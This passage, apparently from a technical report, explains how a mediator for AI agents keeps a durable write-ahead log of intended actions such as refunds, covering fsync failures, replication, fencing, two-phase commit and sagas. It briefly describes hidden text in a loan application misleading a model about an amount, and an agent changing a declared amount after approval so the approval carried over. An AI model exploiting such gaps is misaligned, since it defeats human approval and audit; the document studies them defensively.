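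Rebello and colleagues then tested whether crashing and restarting is enough. They made single writes fail under three Linux file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs, and all three marked the lost data as clean. They also simulated these failures under PostgreSQL, SQLite, Redis, LevelDB and LMDB, and none of the five data stores handled every case correctly. Redis confirmed writes without checking whether fsync had succeeded.

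Two of the results matter for an agent's log. First, ext4 has an optional mode that many developers consider safer because it writes file contents to a journal first. In that mode, an fsync could report success and the error appear only on the next call, by which time a mediator would have released the refund. Second, on ext4 and XFS the page cache still holds the new data after a failed write, so a restarted program can read a log entry that is not on the disk and build on it. The entry disappears when the operating system reuses that memory.

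The study used 2019 versions of the software and a workload that inserted a single item, so it can't establish how any of these products behaves today. Its lessons still suggest a cautious procedure for a mediator:

1. Treat the record as missing and do not send the request.
2. Do not trust a second fsync of the same data.
3. Stop writing, as Beshane's prototype does, and recover from what is on the disk, either by bypassing the page cache or after restarting the machine.
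4. Write the record again in full, preferably to another drive, and wait for that flush to succeed.

A time limit is also necessary where fsync can wait forever, and the mediator should treat a time-out as a failure.

### Copies on other machines

Flushing a record to a drive does not protect it if the drive is destroyed. The usual protection is *replication*, in which a main database, the primary, sends each record to one or more followers. If the primary fails, a follower replaces it in a *failover*.

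Under asynchronous replication, the primary confirms a record before copying it to the follower. If the primary crashes in between, the follower takes over without the record, even though the primary had flushed it to disk. The mediator may already have sent the refund, but the log it now reads has no entry for that refund.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, had a failover of this kind in 2018. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) recounts that maintenance work cut the connection to its main East Coast data center for 43 seconds. Failover software moved the primary databases to the West Coast, but the East Coast machines held several seconds of writes that they had not yet copied there. One busy group of databases had 954 such writes. Because the old machines survived, staff could extract the missing writes and reconcile them, partly by hand. They could not have recovered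 the writes if a fire had destroyed those machines.

ardentperf's *Run Jepsen against CloudNativePG to see sync replication prevent data loss* (2025) reproduced this loss by repeatedly killing the primary of a two-machine PostgreSQL cluster that replicated asynchronously. The test failed in 22 of 93 runs, and in one example, the cluster lost about three seconds of confirmed data.

Under synchronous replication, the primary waits for a follower before it confirms a record. PostgreSQL offers several versions. If the operator has listed a follower as synchronous, the `on` setting makes the primary wait until that follower has flushed the record to disk. With `remote_write`, the primary waits only until the record has reached the follower's operating system, and with `local` it does not wait for the follower at all. If the operator has listed no synchronous follower, `on` makes the primary wait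 only for its own flush to disk. A cluster with the default settings can therefore lose confirmed records at failover, even if its follower is healthy.

Some replicated systems rely on several copies in memory and flush them to disk later. In *NATS 2.12.1*, Kingsbury (2025) tested the durable log of the messaging system NATS, which confirmed messages immediately but flushed them to disk only every two minutes by default. Simulated power failures across the cluster erased 131,418 of 930,005 messages.

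A crash on one machine can be enough to lose a confirmed record. Suppose a cluster has three machines and confirms a record once two of them hold it in memory. One of those two loses power and restarts without the record. It and the third machine now form a majority, so they can carry on without the record while the only machine that has it is slow or unreachable. Kingsbury produced losses of this kind by combining one simulated power failure with paused processes. Synadia, the company behind NATS, describes the flush interval as a choice between performance and durability. For intention records, each machine should flush the record to disk before it counts towards the majority.

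Flushing adds relatively little delay when the machines are far apart. *Multimmit* (2026), a protocol for agreeing on the order of transactions, requires each machine to save its votes before sending them. Turning on flushing raised the median delay from 60 to 68 milliseconds within North America and from 389 to 397 worldwide. Most of the delay had other causes, and distance accounts for much of the difference between the two networks. If a mediator needs a copy in another region, distance will delay every action. The mediator must also stop confirming records when no synchronous follower is available, so a second follower is worth having.

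### Which storage survives which failure

The table shows the minimum that must happen to a record before the mediator acts on it, assuming the hardware honors flush commands.

| Failure | What it erases | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator process crashes | Program memory | A completed write call, or a commit in a separate database |
| Database process crashes | Log entries still in the database's memory | A synchronous commit |
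| Operating system crashes | Program memory and the page cache | A successful fsync |
| Power fails on one machine | Also any drive or controller cache without a battery | A successful fsync that reaches stable storage |
| Power fails during a write | Part of the newest entry | A checksum, and no action until the flush succeeds |
| Fsync reports an error | Possibly the record, even if it is still readable | A fresh copy with its own successful flush |
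| Drive or whole machine is gone for good | Everything on it | A flushed copy on another machine before the acknowledgment |
| Failover to a follower | Records the follower had not received | A synchronous copy on the follower that takes over |
| Power fails on all machines at once | Every copy in memory | A flush on each machine that counts towards the acknowledgment |
| Fire or flood destroys the site | Every disk there | A flushed copy at another site before the acknowledgment |

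## Writing the record before the action runs

A durable log protects the 450-dollar refund only if the record is in the log before the agent sends the request. Databases have dealt with the same ordering problem for decades with the write-ahead rule, which partly applies to agents.

### The rule in databases

A database keeps its data in *pages*, which it changes in memory and writes back to disk later. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method with two ordering requirements. The database may not overwrite a page on disk until the log records needed to undo the change are on stable storage. It also may not treat a transaction as complete until the log, up to and including the transaction's commit record, is on stable storage.

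Every log record gets a *log sequence number*, higher than the one before, and each page carries the number of the last record that changed it. Before writing a page that carries the number 812 back to disk, the database makes sure that the log is on disk up to record 812. After a crash, the number on the page shows which changes it already contains. The database repeats the missing ones, including those of unfinished transactions, and then reverses the unfinished transactions. It can do both because the log describes how to redo and undo each change, such as by adding 5 to a balance or subtracting it. The database also logs the reversals, so it can still recover if it crashes again during recovery.

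### What changes when the action is a payment

For an agent, sending a request corresponds to overwriting the page, so the mediator may not send a request until an intention record naming it is durable. After a restart, the mediator can likewise replay the log from the beginning to rebuild the agent's conversation and its list of open actions.

Undo mostly doesn't carry over to agents because, as Balakrishnan and colleagues point out, an agent's action can be any piece of code, with no fixed format and no matching reversal. *L3M* saves a file's old contents before a tool overwrites them, so it can undo changes to files it controls, but it cannot recall a web request. Reversing a refund means asking the customer for the money back, which is a new action that can fail and needs its own intention record.

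Redo is also unsafe. A database can safely repeat a change because the page's number shows whether the change is already there. The payment service stores no such number from the mediator's log, so the log alone can't show whether the 450 dollars went out. (An idempotency key, where the service accepts one, fills much of this gap.)

### Recording what the model chose

A model may also answer differently when asked again. Arslan had a model extract the details of 50 loan applications several times, with the same prompt, random seed and temperature (a setting that controls randomness). Compared with the first run, one of the 50 outputs (2 percent) changed in the second run, and a different one changed in the third. If every call independently had a 2 percent chance of changing, a replay of 50 calls would fully match the original about 36 percent of the time.

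Suppose the mediator crashes after writing the intention record for a 450-dollar refund, restarts, and queries the model again, and this time the model proposes 400 dollars. The log now has an in-doubt refund of 450 dollars and a new proposal for 400, and the customer may receive both. If the mediator runs the new call under the old record, the 400-dollar refund has no intention record.

The mediator should therefore save each reply when it arrives and read it back during recovery. *AgentRewind* (2026) stores the messages sent to the model, its parameters, the tool descriptions, the full response and the token usage. When it restores an agent, it returns the recorded response and tool results without contacting the model's provider or running the tools. *L3M* also logs the decisions made by its *hooks*, which are small programs that determine how an agent responds to an incoming event. A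 replay reads the logged decision instead of running the hook again.

Saving the reply is enough for recovery, but an auditor may also want to see the request sent to the model. *L3M* adds short model-specific notes to each request and leaves them out of the log, so reconstructing a request exactly also requires the version of the notes in use at the time.

### The protocol for one action

1. The mediator appends the model's reply to the log.
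2. It extracts the tool call, gives it an action ID and computes a hash of its arguments. Nothing may change the arguments after this.
3. It checks that exact call against its rules. If a person has to approve the call, their answer goes into the log with the same hash.
4. It appends the intention record and waits for the log to confirm that the record is durable. If the write fails or times out, it does not send the request.
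5. It gives the executor only the record's position in the log. The executor reads the call from there, confirms that no other process has taken over, and sends the request.
6. It appends a result record with whatever came back, including "unknown" after a time-out.
7. It returns the result to the model.

In pseudocode:

```
handle(reply):
    r = log.append(reply)
    call = freeze(parse(reply))
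    decision = check(call)
    if decision != ALLOW:
        log.append(refusal(call, decision))
        return
    p = log.append_and_flush(intention(call, decision, r, my_term))
    execute(p)              # reached only if the flush succeeded

execute(p):
    i = log.read(p)
    if log.superseded(i.term): return
    answer = send(i.call)   # a reply, an error or UNKNOWN
    log.append(result(i.id, answer))
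```

The `term` is a number identifying the process in charge. A restarted mediator must not simply call `execute` on an intention that has no result, because the request may already have gone out.

One flush per action is enough when no person is involved. Flushing the log up to the intention record also saves every earlier entry, including the model's reply and the previous action's result record.

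| Record | Fields |
|---|---|
| Model output | ID; model and parameters; messages and tool descriptions sent; full reply |
| Intention | Action ID; agent and session; tool; full arguments and their hash; the decision, the version of the rules and any approver; ID of the model output; term number; idempotency key, if the service accepts one |
| Result | Action ID; outcome (done, refused, failed or unknown); the service's reply and reference number; time; whether the executor or a later check supplied the outcome |

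*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025), an early agent framework with write-ahead logging, gives each logged action an ID, a time, a source, a destination and a status of "incomplete" or "complete". Two statuses are too few for a payment, because an auditor needs to distinguish a refund that the payment service refused from one that timed out.

The hash ties the decision to the arguments. An earlier version of Janus lacked this link and attached a person's approval to an attempt number instead. Arslan found that an agent waiting for approval of an amount of 100 could change its declaration to 1,000,000, and Janus would count the approval for the new amount. A restart could cause the same error, because Janus held the proposal only in memory and then applied the approval to whatever the agent declared next. The system's own audit still passed, because every record was well formed and in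 the right order. Arslan fixed this by saving the proposal together with the question put to the approver, and then closed five ways around the fix that later reviews found.

### Proving that every effect has a record

The proof needs three assumptions.

- Coverage: every effect inside the declared boundary results from a request that the executor sent.
- Logged intentions only: the executor sends a request only after the log has confirmed an intention record that names that exact request.
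- Durable writes: the log confirms a record only once it is durable, and a durable record survives every failure the designer has named.

For an effect *e*, let *D* be the moment its intention record becomes durable, *C* the moment the log confirms this, *S* the moment the executor sends the request, and *E* the moment of the effect. The third assumption gives *D* ≤ *C*, the second gives *C* < *S*, and the first gives *S* < *E*. Together:

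*D* ≤ *C* < *S* < *E*

A crash at any time *T* cannot leave an effect without an intention record. If *T* comes before *S*, the request never leaves, so there is no effect to record. If *T* comes at or after *S*, the record was already durable and survives the crash, whether the money moves before or after *T*.

More crashes make no difference, because the argument applies to each request separately. It does require the recovery code to meet the same assumptions.

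Writing the record before the action runs extends the lemma from Rhodes and Kang, which has the recorder seal an event before each change but doesn't cover whether the sealed event survives a crash. Arslan notes that this ordering was not tested under failure.

The proof does not cover results, and it does not rule out an executor sending the same logged refund twice. The table applies the proof to failures from earlier sections and a few others.

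| Failure | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| The agent's script pays a refund with a key it found | Coverage |
| A restart script calls the payment service directly | Coverage |
| The mediator logs after acting, or in the background | Logged intentions only |
| A client library stops waiting for a decision and runs the call | Logged intentions only |
| The mediator asks the model again and runs the new call under the old record | Logged intentions only |
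| The database confirms a commit before flushing it | Durable writes |
| The mediator trusts a second fsync after the first one failed | Durable writes |
| A follower takes over without the newest records | Durable writes |
| One record, "ran cleanup.sh", covers 400 deleted files | None; the record exists but is too vague |
| The executor sends one logged refund twice | None; both effects have the same record |

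### Holding effects in an outbox

The mediator can also crash after writing an intention record but before giving it to the executor. The guarantee still holds, but the log now contains an approved refund that nothing will send.

An *outbox* is a store of outgoing requests. A separate process, the relay, sends each request only after its record is durable. The simplest design keeps the outbox in the same database as the log and writes the intention record and the outgoing request in one transaction. After a crash, either both exist or neither does, and the restarted relay finds any request still waiting.

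The relay can crash too. In Janus, the relay saves a durable record marked RELEASING before it delivers a request. A request without that record was never sent. If the record exists but has no confirmation after it, the request may have been sent, and Janus sends it again, which can produce duplicates. Janus stores an idempotency key with each held request, but its proxy does not pass the key to the tool, so Arslan warns that a tool that crashes partway through a call may receive it twice.

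An outbox can also hold effects until a later check has passed. According to Arslan, a system called Cordon holds a task's external effects and checks the whole task before releasing any of them. The agent has no confirmation while the outbox holds the request. That is fine for a refund at the end of a task, but not for a booking whose reference number the agent needs for the next step.

### When a replaced process acts late

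A process that has frozen can be mistaken for a dead one. The usual protection is a *lease*, a right to act that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it. A lease leaves a gap:

1. At 12:00:00, mediator A writes the intention record for the refund. Its lease runs until 12:00:10.
2. At 12:00:01, A checks its lease, finds it valid, and freezes just before sending.
3. At 12:00:10, the lease expires and mediator B takes over. B finds an intention with no result, learns from the payment service that no refund exists, and sends one.
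4. At 12:00:20, A resumes at its next line of code and sends the same refund.

The customer receives 900 dollars. B's check was correct when B made it. A shorter lease doesn't help, because A can freeze at any point between the check and the send.

Fencing deals with this by numbering the processes. Each takeover gets a higher term number, so if A has 7, B has 8. B first appends an entry announcing term 8, and every reader of the log ignores any entries from term 7 after that one. Restate, a service that saves a program's progress so that it can resume after a crash, works this way. Ewen, Farghal and Rohrmann (2025) explain in *Building a modern Durable Execution Engine from First Principles* that the old leader steps down when it reaches the new leader's entry in the log, and anything it appended after that entry doesn't count.

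The executor in the pseudocode therefore checks the log for a takeover before it acts. If A's intention lands just after B's announcement, the write succeeds, but every reader will ignore the record. If the executor acted on it, the effect would have no valid intention record.

Fencing the log does not stop a request that A has already read and is about to send, because the payment service doesn't read the log. According to Restate's documentation, if the connection to a running step breaks, Restate starts a new attempt and discards the old one's result, but the old code keeps running and its requests still go out. A program can pass along a signal that tells the old attempt to stop, but the signal can't recall a request that has already reached the other system.

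The outside system has to reject the late request. A database the operator controls can store the highest term number it has seen and refuse writes with a lower one. A payment service run by another company is unlikely to accept term numbers, so each mediator should have its own key, and B should revoke A's key before doing anything else. If B asks about the refund before revoking the key, A can still send its request in between. If neither method is possible, Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the actions must tolerate duplicates.

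### Janus, a system built on this order

Janus combines most of these parts, and Arslan tested it by killing it repeatedly. A single process writes the log, and the system computes the state of every task from the log alone. The main rule, which Arslan calls "evidence before effect", is that the coordinator, which moves each task forward, always appends a record before acting on it. A restarted coordinator therefore reads the log and reaches the same state.

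Actions can take two paths. On the stricter one, a proxy stands in front of an unmodified tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A refund would go through it like this:

1. The proxy turns the agent's call into a step and holds it.
2. Janus logs the proposal, with its amount.
3. Its checks decide, using only facts that are already in the log. If a person has to approve, Janus logs the question, logs the answer when it arrives, and then decides again.
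4. Once the task has committed, the outbox makes the RELEASING record durable and the proxy delivers the call.

If a check fails, the tool server never receives the call. Recording people's answers as log entries also lets a replay reuse the approval someone gave, without asking them again.

The other path is the cooperative library, which relies on the agent's own program to obey a refusal. The proposal and the decision are normally durable before the program acts. But some checks are due only before an effect is released, and if an irreversible step has only checks of this kind, the library runs the step before Janus has decided them. On the proxy path, Janus refuses a plan containing such a step at the start.

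#### The crash tests

Arslan wrote 14 scenarios, including a retry, a refused action, a failed reversal and two tasks competing for one resource. The tests killed the coordinator at every transition and compared the outcome with an uninterrupted run. They killed it 144 times with everything in one process and 81 times with Janus running as a separate service, using 13 of the scenarios in each setup. Every resumed task ended as it should have.

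In a longer test, Arslan repeatedly killed the process that writes the log over a total of 72 hours and found no integrity violations after 81,033 rounds of killing and recovery. This is strong evidence about process crashes but much weaker evidence about power cuts, because killing a process leaves the operating system's cache intact. The test also ran on only one kind of machine, a Mac laptop.

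Janus lost data in a failover. Arslan killed the primary while it was writing and promoted a follower that had been copying its log. The follower accepted its first new record 185 milliseconds later, but one acknowledged write in 40 was missing, even though the remaining log passed verification. The protocol's steps were in the right order, but its assumption of durable writes failed because Janus had acknowledged a record before the follower had it.

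#### The cost

Janus added a median of 5.39 milliseconds to a step when one task ran at a time on an empty log, and 13.46 milliseconds when eight ran at a time with 2,000 tasks already in the log. With 64 tasks at a time, the median was about 22 to 28 milliseconds, close to Arslan's limit of 25, and with 256 it was 65.9. The checks took at most 0.02 milliseconds. At high load, most of the delay came from updating Janus's view of the log before each decision, and less came from appending the records.

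These times come from a virtual machine, and Arslan acknowledges that its disk may have confirmed flushes without performing them, so real hardware could be slower. A test with a language model gives a better idea of the delay in practice, because Janus ran directly on the laptop with full flushes. Janus took a median of 111 milliseconds per loan application, compared with 1,351 for the model, so it added about 8 percent to the model's time.

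#### What the model test adds

In the same test, the model approved six loans above the bank's limit when the limit was missing from its prompt. An agent without Janus paid all six, and the agent with Janus paid none. A simple three-line check on the amount stopped the payments, so the comparison barely tests Janus's log, and Arslan notes that the same check would have stopped them in the plain agent too. With Janus, though, an auditor can find the model's reasons, the amount and the refusal in the log. This test used the library path, so it did not exercise the outbox.

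A log can also accurately record a payment of the wrong amount. Text hidden in one application made the model read a request for 40,000 euros as 4,000. In a later run where every application was approved, Janus paid the 4,000 and logged it accurately. Only the original application shows the mistake, which is a good reason to keep the model's input in the log.

### L3M and durable-execution engines

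*L3M* follows the same order with a different structure. Only one process, the sequencer, writes to an agent's log. On each pass, it uses the log to decide what should happen next, records those steps, and only then starts the model calls and tools they name. The calls and tools run separately and report back, so a slow tool doesn't hold up the log. After a crash, the system restarts without a special recovery mode and closes any call left open, just as if someone had interrupted it.

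*L3M*'s developers at Amazon wrote it in Lean, a language that can check proofs, and proved properties of the running code, including that it starts each logged action only once. They argue, but have not proved, that the separate checks work together as intended. By contrast, Arslan's kill tests cover all of Janus at once, but only for the crashes they caused.

*Durable-execution engines* are general services for resuming interrupted programs, and many developers already run agents on them. Their current documentation shows that some log each step before running it and others do not, although people often describe the engines in general as doing so.

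Temporal comes closest to writing an intention record before each action runs. When a program reaches an action, the service records the action's type and arguments in the history before queuing it, according to Temporal's *Events and Event History*. This entry can serve as an intention record if the designer includes the mediator's decision in the arguments. But Temporal writes the entry for the start of the action only when the action ends. Until a refund ends, the history looks the same whether no worker has picked it up or a third attempt is under way.

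Those attempts can have real effects. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that completes an action and crashes just before reporting it. Temporal then runs the action again. If the action was a refund, the history shows one completed refund, but the customer may have received two. Temporal also ends any run whose history exceeds 51,200 events, so a long-lived agent has to continue in a new run, and an auditor has to join the histories.

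Restate's basic step, `ctx.run`, departs from the write-ahead rule because the program runs the code first and sends the result to Restate afterwards. Ewen, Farghal and Rohrmann consider the step to have happened once that result is in the log. Restate's *Interface Protocol.RunCommandMessageOrBuilder* lists fields for a name and a completion number in the step's own entry, but none for arguments. If the program pays the refund and crashes before sending the result, that entry will not contain the amount or the order number. Restate does log calls between services before delivering them, so a designer can get the right order by putting the refund in its own service.

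Amazon's toolkit for its Lambda service lets developers choose whether a step waits for its start entry to be saved. By default, the toolkit begins saving the entry and runs the code without waiting for confirmation, according to AWS's *Idempotency and retries*. In "at-most-once" mode, it waits for the entry to commit first. After an interruption, that mode raises an error instead of running the step again, as the default would. The mode applies to each attempt separately, though, and AWS's *Step* lists a default of six attempts in the Go and Rust versions. A designer who wants a payment to run only once has to turn off retries as well.

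| System | Durable before the action runs | If a crash leaves no result |
|---|---|---|
| Janus, through the proxy | The call, the decision and the RELEASING record | Sends the call again |
| *L3M* | The call | Closes the call as interrupted |
| Temporal | The action's type and arguments | Runs it again, if retries are on |
| Restate, `ctx.run` | Nothing that gives the arguments | Runs it again |
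| AWS, default mode | Possibly nothing | Runs it again |
| AWS, at-most-once mode | A start entry | Raises an error, then follows the retry setting |

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that such engines suit agents badly because a developer has to lay out the steps in advance and supply a reversal for each one. The objection about reversals still stands, but the first looks too strong. In *Durable AI Loops*, Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025) wrap each model call and tool call in an ordinary agent loop as a step, so the sequence can take shape while the agent runs. They note that parallel tool calls need extra work because they may come in a different order on replay.

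An engine that runs steps before logging them can still provide the guarantee if the designer splits the refund into two steps. The first step only returns the complete intention record. The second step pays the refund using arguments from that record, and starts only after the engine confirms that it has stored the record. The engine may still run the second step twice, but every payment will have a record that was stored before it.

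## Where side effects in the world break the guarantee

Writing the intention record first puts every refund in the log, but after a crash the log may still not show whether the money moved. More careful logging cannot fix this, because the mediator's only evidence of the payment is a reply that can be lost in a crash.

### Two crashes that leave the same log

Suppose the mediator has made the intention record for the 450-dollar refund durable and has started to send the request. Consider two runs.

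- Run A: the mediator crashes just before the payment, and the request is lost on the way. No money moves.
- Run B: the request arrives, the payment service moves 450 dollars, and the mediator crashes just before the confirmation arrives.

Let *D*(A) and *D*(B) be everything the mediator has in durable storage after each crash. Both contain the model's reply, the decision and the intention record. Only the confirmation could have made them differ, and it didn't arrive in either run, so *D*(A) = *D*(B).

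A recovery program that reads only this state must do the same thing in both runs. If it sends the refund again, the customer receives 900 dollars in run B, and if it does nothing, the customer never gets the money in run A. The result record has the same problem, since "paid" is false in run A and "not paid" is false in run B.

Choosing at random whether to resend doesn't help. If the program resends with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p* in run A and *p* in run B. These probabilities add up to 1, so the program is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the runs.

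Extra records don't help either. Anything the mediator writes before the payment is the same in both runs, even a note that it has sent the request, because the network can still lose the request after that. The mediator can write a record that depends on the payment only after the payment happens, and the crash can always occur between the two.

The intention guarantee still holds because both runs have the record. The no-false-records guarantee can also hold if recovery writes "unknown", which is true in both runs. The outcome guarantee fails, but only when recovery has no other source of information. The payment service's ledger differs between the two runs, so a mediator that can query it may still learn the outcome.

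Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested a similar pair of crashes on a runtime that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions. They killed the runtime 50 times after it had logged a pending effect but before the effect ran, and all 50 effects were lost. They killed it another 50 times after the effect ran but before the log marked the effect as complete, and found no lost effects and no duplicates. One would expect these results if recovery never repeats a pending effect, which prevents duplicates after the second kind of crash but loses the effect after the first.

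### Three older forms of the problem

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described this limit in 1975 with two groups of gangsters, and Gray retold it with two generals in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978). *Two-phase commit*, by Anderson and Woos, uses Caesar and Antony, who must attack together because either army will be destroyed if it attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy can kill or delay. Caesar proposes attacking at dawn and Antony agrees, but Antony can't tell whether his reply arrived. If Caesar sends a confirmation, he can't tell whether it arrived either.

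No number of messengers is enough. Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The enemy may kill the last messenger. The general who sent that messenger can't tell whether the message arrived, and so attacks whether or not it did. The other general must therefore attack even without the last message. The plan would then work with one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest.

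In the refund example, the service's confirmation is the last message, and a mediator crash has the same effect as killing the messenger. Requiring the mediator to acknowledge the confirmation would make the acknowledgment the last message. The refund is easier in one respect, because a log entry can be late, whereas the generals have to attack at the same time. If the service keeps its answer and the connection returns, the missing entry can still be added.

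Research on *rollback recovery* also ran into this limit. In rollback recovery, programs that exchange messages save enough of their history to return to a consistent earlier point after a crash. Strom and Yemini (1985) let programs run ahead of what they had saved, then roll back any that depended on something a crash had erased. But effects outside the system can't be rolled back. A 2002 survey by Elnozahy, Alvisi, Wang and Johnson gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot take back its banknotes. Deciding when to release output is called the *output commit problem*, and the standard solution is to wait until the state that produced the output is certain to be recoverable.

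For an agent, that state includes the model's reply and the mediator's decision, so the write-ahead rule is a form of output commit. The rule doesn't show whether the output left the system.

The *end-to-end argument* of Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) is that some functions can be complete only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a connection. A network can confirm that a message reached the target machine, but the sender usually wants to know whether the target acted on it. A more reliable queue between the mediator and the payment service would usefully reduce the number of lost requests, but only the service can confirm that it made the payment.

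### How two-phase commit would bind the log to the effect

Databases have a way to make two systems commit together. In course notes, Dahlin introduces it as a solvable relative of the generals' problem, in which two machines must both do something or both not do it, though not necessarily at the same moment. *Two-phase commit* would handle the refund like this:

1. The mediator acts as *coordinator*. It gives the log database the record and the payment service the refund, and both do the work provisionally.
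2. It asks both of them, the *participants*, whether they can commit.
3. A participant that can commit saves everything it needs to finish the work, along with a "ready" record, and votes yes. One that can't votes no and cancels its part.
4. If both vote yes, the mediator makes a commit record durable. This is the decision. If either votes no or fails to answer in time, the mediator decides to abort.
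5. The mediator sends the decision to both and repeats it until each has acknowledged. The log entry becomes final and the payment service moves the money.

This gets around the earlier proof because the service does not pay until the decision is durable. If the restarted mediator finds no commit record, it tells both participants to abort, since the money can't have moved. If it finds one, it resends the decision, and a participant that has already committed that transaction just acknowledges.

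A commit protocol may force a participant to wait. *Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of a textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, sets out the rules for such a protocol. All processes that reach a decision must reach the same one, none may reverse it, and they may commit only if every process votes yes. A process can abort on its own until it votes yes. After that, it is in its *uncertainty period* and may neither commit nor abort until it learns the decision.

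If the mediator crashes at that point, the payment service isn't allowed to release or spend the 450 dollars it has set aside. It stays blocked until the mediator returns or another participant tells it the decision. If the service crashes too, it can't determine the decision from its own log when it restarts. No protocol can eliminate the uncertainty period, because a process would have to cast its vote and learn everyone else's at the same instant.

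The term "in doubt" comes from this situation. In the slides for Silberschatz, Korth and Sudarshan's *Database System Concepts*, an in-doubt transaction has a ready record but no commit or abort record. The payment service may be left in doubt under two-phase commit, and the mediator is left in doubt without it.

That helps explain why a payment service is unlikely to agree. *Distributed transactions* (Krzyzanowski, 2018) lists among the protocol's assumptions that no system fails permanently and that the systems can always communicate. A company can try to ensure this for its own databases, but a payment service with thousands of customers can't assume it about each customer's mediator. The service would have to keep money on hold whenever a mediator went down.

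Standards such as XA and WS-AtomicTransaction can connect different kinds of systems this way, but Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that long or highly concurrent transactions can cause chains of rollbacks or severe slowdowns. An agent that spends several seconds querying a model during a transaction would hold its locks all that time. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web interfaces, mail servers and file operations have no such protocol. Even if an email server did take part, it would still have to pass the message to the recipient's server, which is another system.

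Some services offer a weaker version, *try-confirm-cancel*. A hotel might hold a room until six o'clock while it waits for the mediator to confirm or cancel the booking. If the mediator crashes, the hold can expire, so the hotel never waits forever. But if the mediator recovers at seven, its confirmation may be too late.

### When one atomic step is possible

If the log and the effect are in the same database, an ordinary transaction is enough. Suppose the shop gives the customer store credit instead of sending money. The mediator can change the balance and write the result record together:

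```
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 450 WHERE id = 7719;
INSERT INTO agent_log (action_id, tool, arguments, outcome)
  VALUES ('a-1042', 'store_credit',
          '{"customer": 7719, "amount": 450}', 'done');
COMMIT;
```

After a crash, the database contains both the change and its log entry, or neither. The proof no longer applies, because the effect is part of the durable state that recovery reads. If the database rejects the change, it also discards the log entry, so an operator who wants failed attempts in the log should still write the intention record first, in a separate transaction. The agent's database account also must not have permission to edit the log table.

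The effect can also include the action's ID. If the store credit is in another team's database, the mediator can have that database save the ID in the same transaction as the new balance. After a restart, the mediator looks for the ID to check whether the change was made. The log sequence number on each database page serves the same purpose. A later change could overwrite an ID kept in the customer's row, so a separate table of completed action IDs is safer. A missing ID proves that the change never happened only if the old request can no longer arrive.

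### What the target allows

How much a mediator can promise depends mostly on the system it acts on. The useful properties are these, and a target may have several of them:

- Joint commit: the effect and its result record become final in one step.
- Holding back: the mediator can delay the effect until it has checked the rest of the task.
- Undoing: the mediator can restore the earlier state exactly.
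- Compensating: a second action makes up for the first, perhaps at a cost.
- Recognising repeats: the target can tell that a request is a duplicate and does not act on it again.
- Answering queries: the target can report later whether the action happened.
- None of these: the effect starts when the request arrives, and nobody can stop it, reverse it or reliably check it.

After a crash, a mediator may not know whether an action took effect. It can still undo a file write if it saved the old contents, because restoring them gives the right result either way, provided nobody else has changed the file. Compensating is safe only if the original action took effect. If the mediator charges a customer 450 dollars to reverse a refund that never went out, the customer is 450 dollars short. The mediator therefore has to determine whether an action took effect before compensating for it.

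The table shows the best guarantee usually possible for each kind of effect, assuming every call goes through the mediator and the write-ahead rule holds.

| Effect | What the target usually allows | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Row in the log's own database | Joint commit, undoing | The effect and a true result record, or neither |
| Refund through a payment service | Often recognising repeats and answering queries | Intention record always; outcome once the service answers |
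| Hotel booking | Holding a room, cancelling (sometimes for a fee), answering queries | Intention record always; outcome after a lookup; a cancellation fee may remain |
| Email | Holding back until release | Intention record always; outcome possibly never known |
| Shell script | Holding back or undoing for local files, if it runs on a copy; often nothing for network calls | Intention record for the command; for local files, all changes or none |
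| Robot movement | Holding back; sensors may answer queries about position | Intention record always; position now, but not everything that happened on the way |

Individual services differ a good deal. Careful wording of a command can also make its effect safer to repeat. "Move the arm to position 40" is safer to repeat than "move the arm forward 10 centimetres", which moves the arm another 10 centimetres each time. Repeating either command is unsafe if someone has since reached into the arm's path.

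### Compensation and sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem turned compensation into a general method in 1987. A *saga* splits a long transaction into smaller ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and gives each a compensating transaction, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If *T*₃ fails after the first two have committed, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁. The system doesn't have to hold locks for the whole job, but other users can see the intermediate states, and a compensation can itself fail.

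An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so Perera and colleagues work backwards from a log of what it did. Their software records each tool call as pending before it runs and as completed afterwards. When a call fails, the software retries it if the error looks temporary, then uses a model to suggest an alternative. If that fails too, the software compensates for everything done so far, starting with the latest action. The developer's settings or a label on the tool identify which tool reverses which, for example by pairing "book flight" with "cancel flight". If there is neither, the software uses a model to identify the pair.

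In the hardest test Perera and colleagues ran, an agent had to book flights for three unrelated people. The third booking was set up to fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. The software succeeded in two of three runs, a planning system called SagaLLM in one, and plain agents in none. When the researchers repeated the test with a stronger model, every method failed all three runs. This is a very small number of runs, but the results are a reason not to let a model choose the compensating action.

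Two weaknesses matter more for a log. The first is that if the software finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so a rollback could finish without any mention of an email that had been sent. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that raising an error would disrupt harmless calls, such as printing a line of text. A separate label for "has effects, cannot be reversed" would avoid the confusion. The second is that a compensation often needs something from the original reply. A flight cancellation, for example, needs the booking reference, which the mediator doesn't have if the reply was lost.

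A crash can leave it unclear whether a compensation finished, as with any other action. Mohammadi and colleagues tested what happens to the record when compensations fail. When they injected failures at a rate of 30 percent, a version without labels for unfinished clean-up reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean when they had left something behind. The normal version misreported none.

Several recent designs promise agents the all-or-nothing behavior of database transactions. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) limits this to "recoverable effects", which the system rolls back or compensates if a required step fails. These effects do not include an email that has already been sent.

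### Atomix: releasing effects at commit

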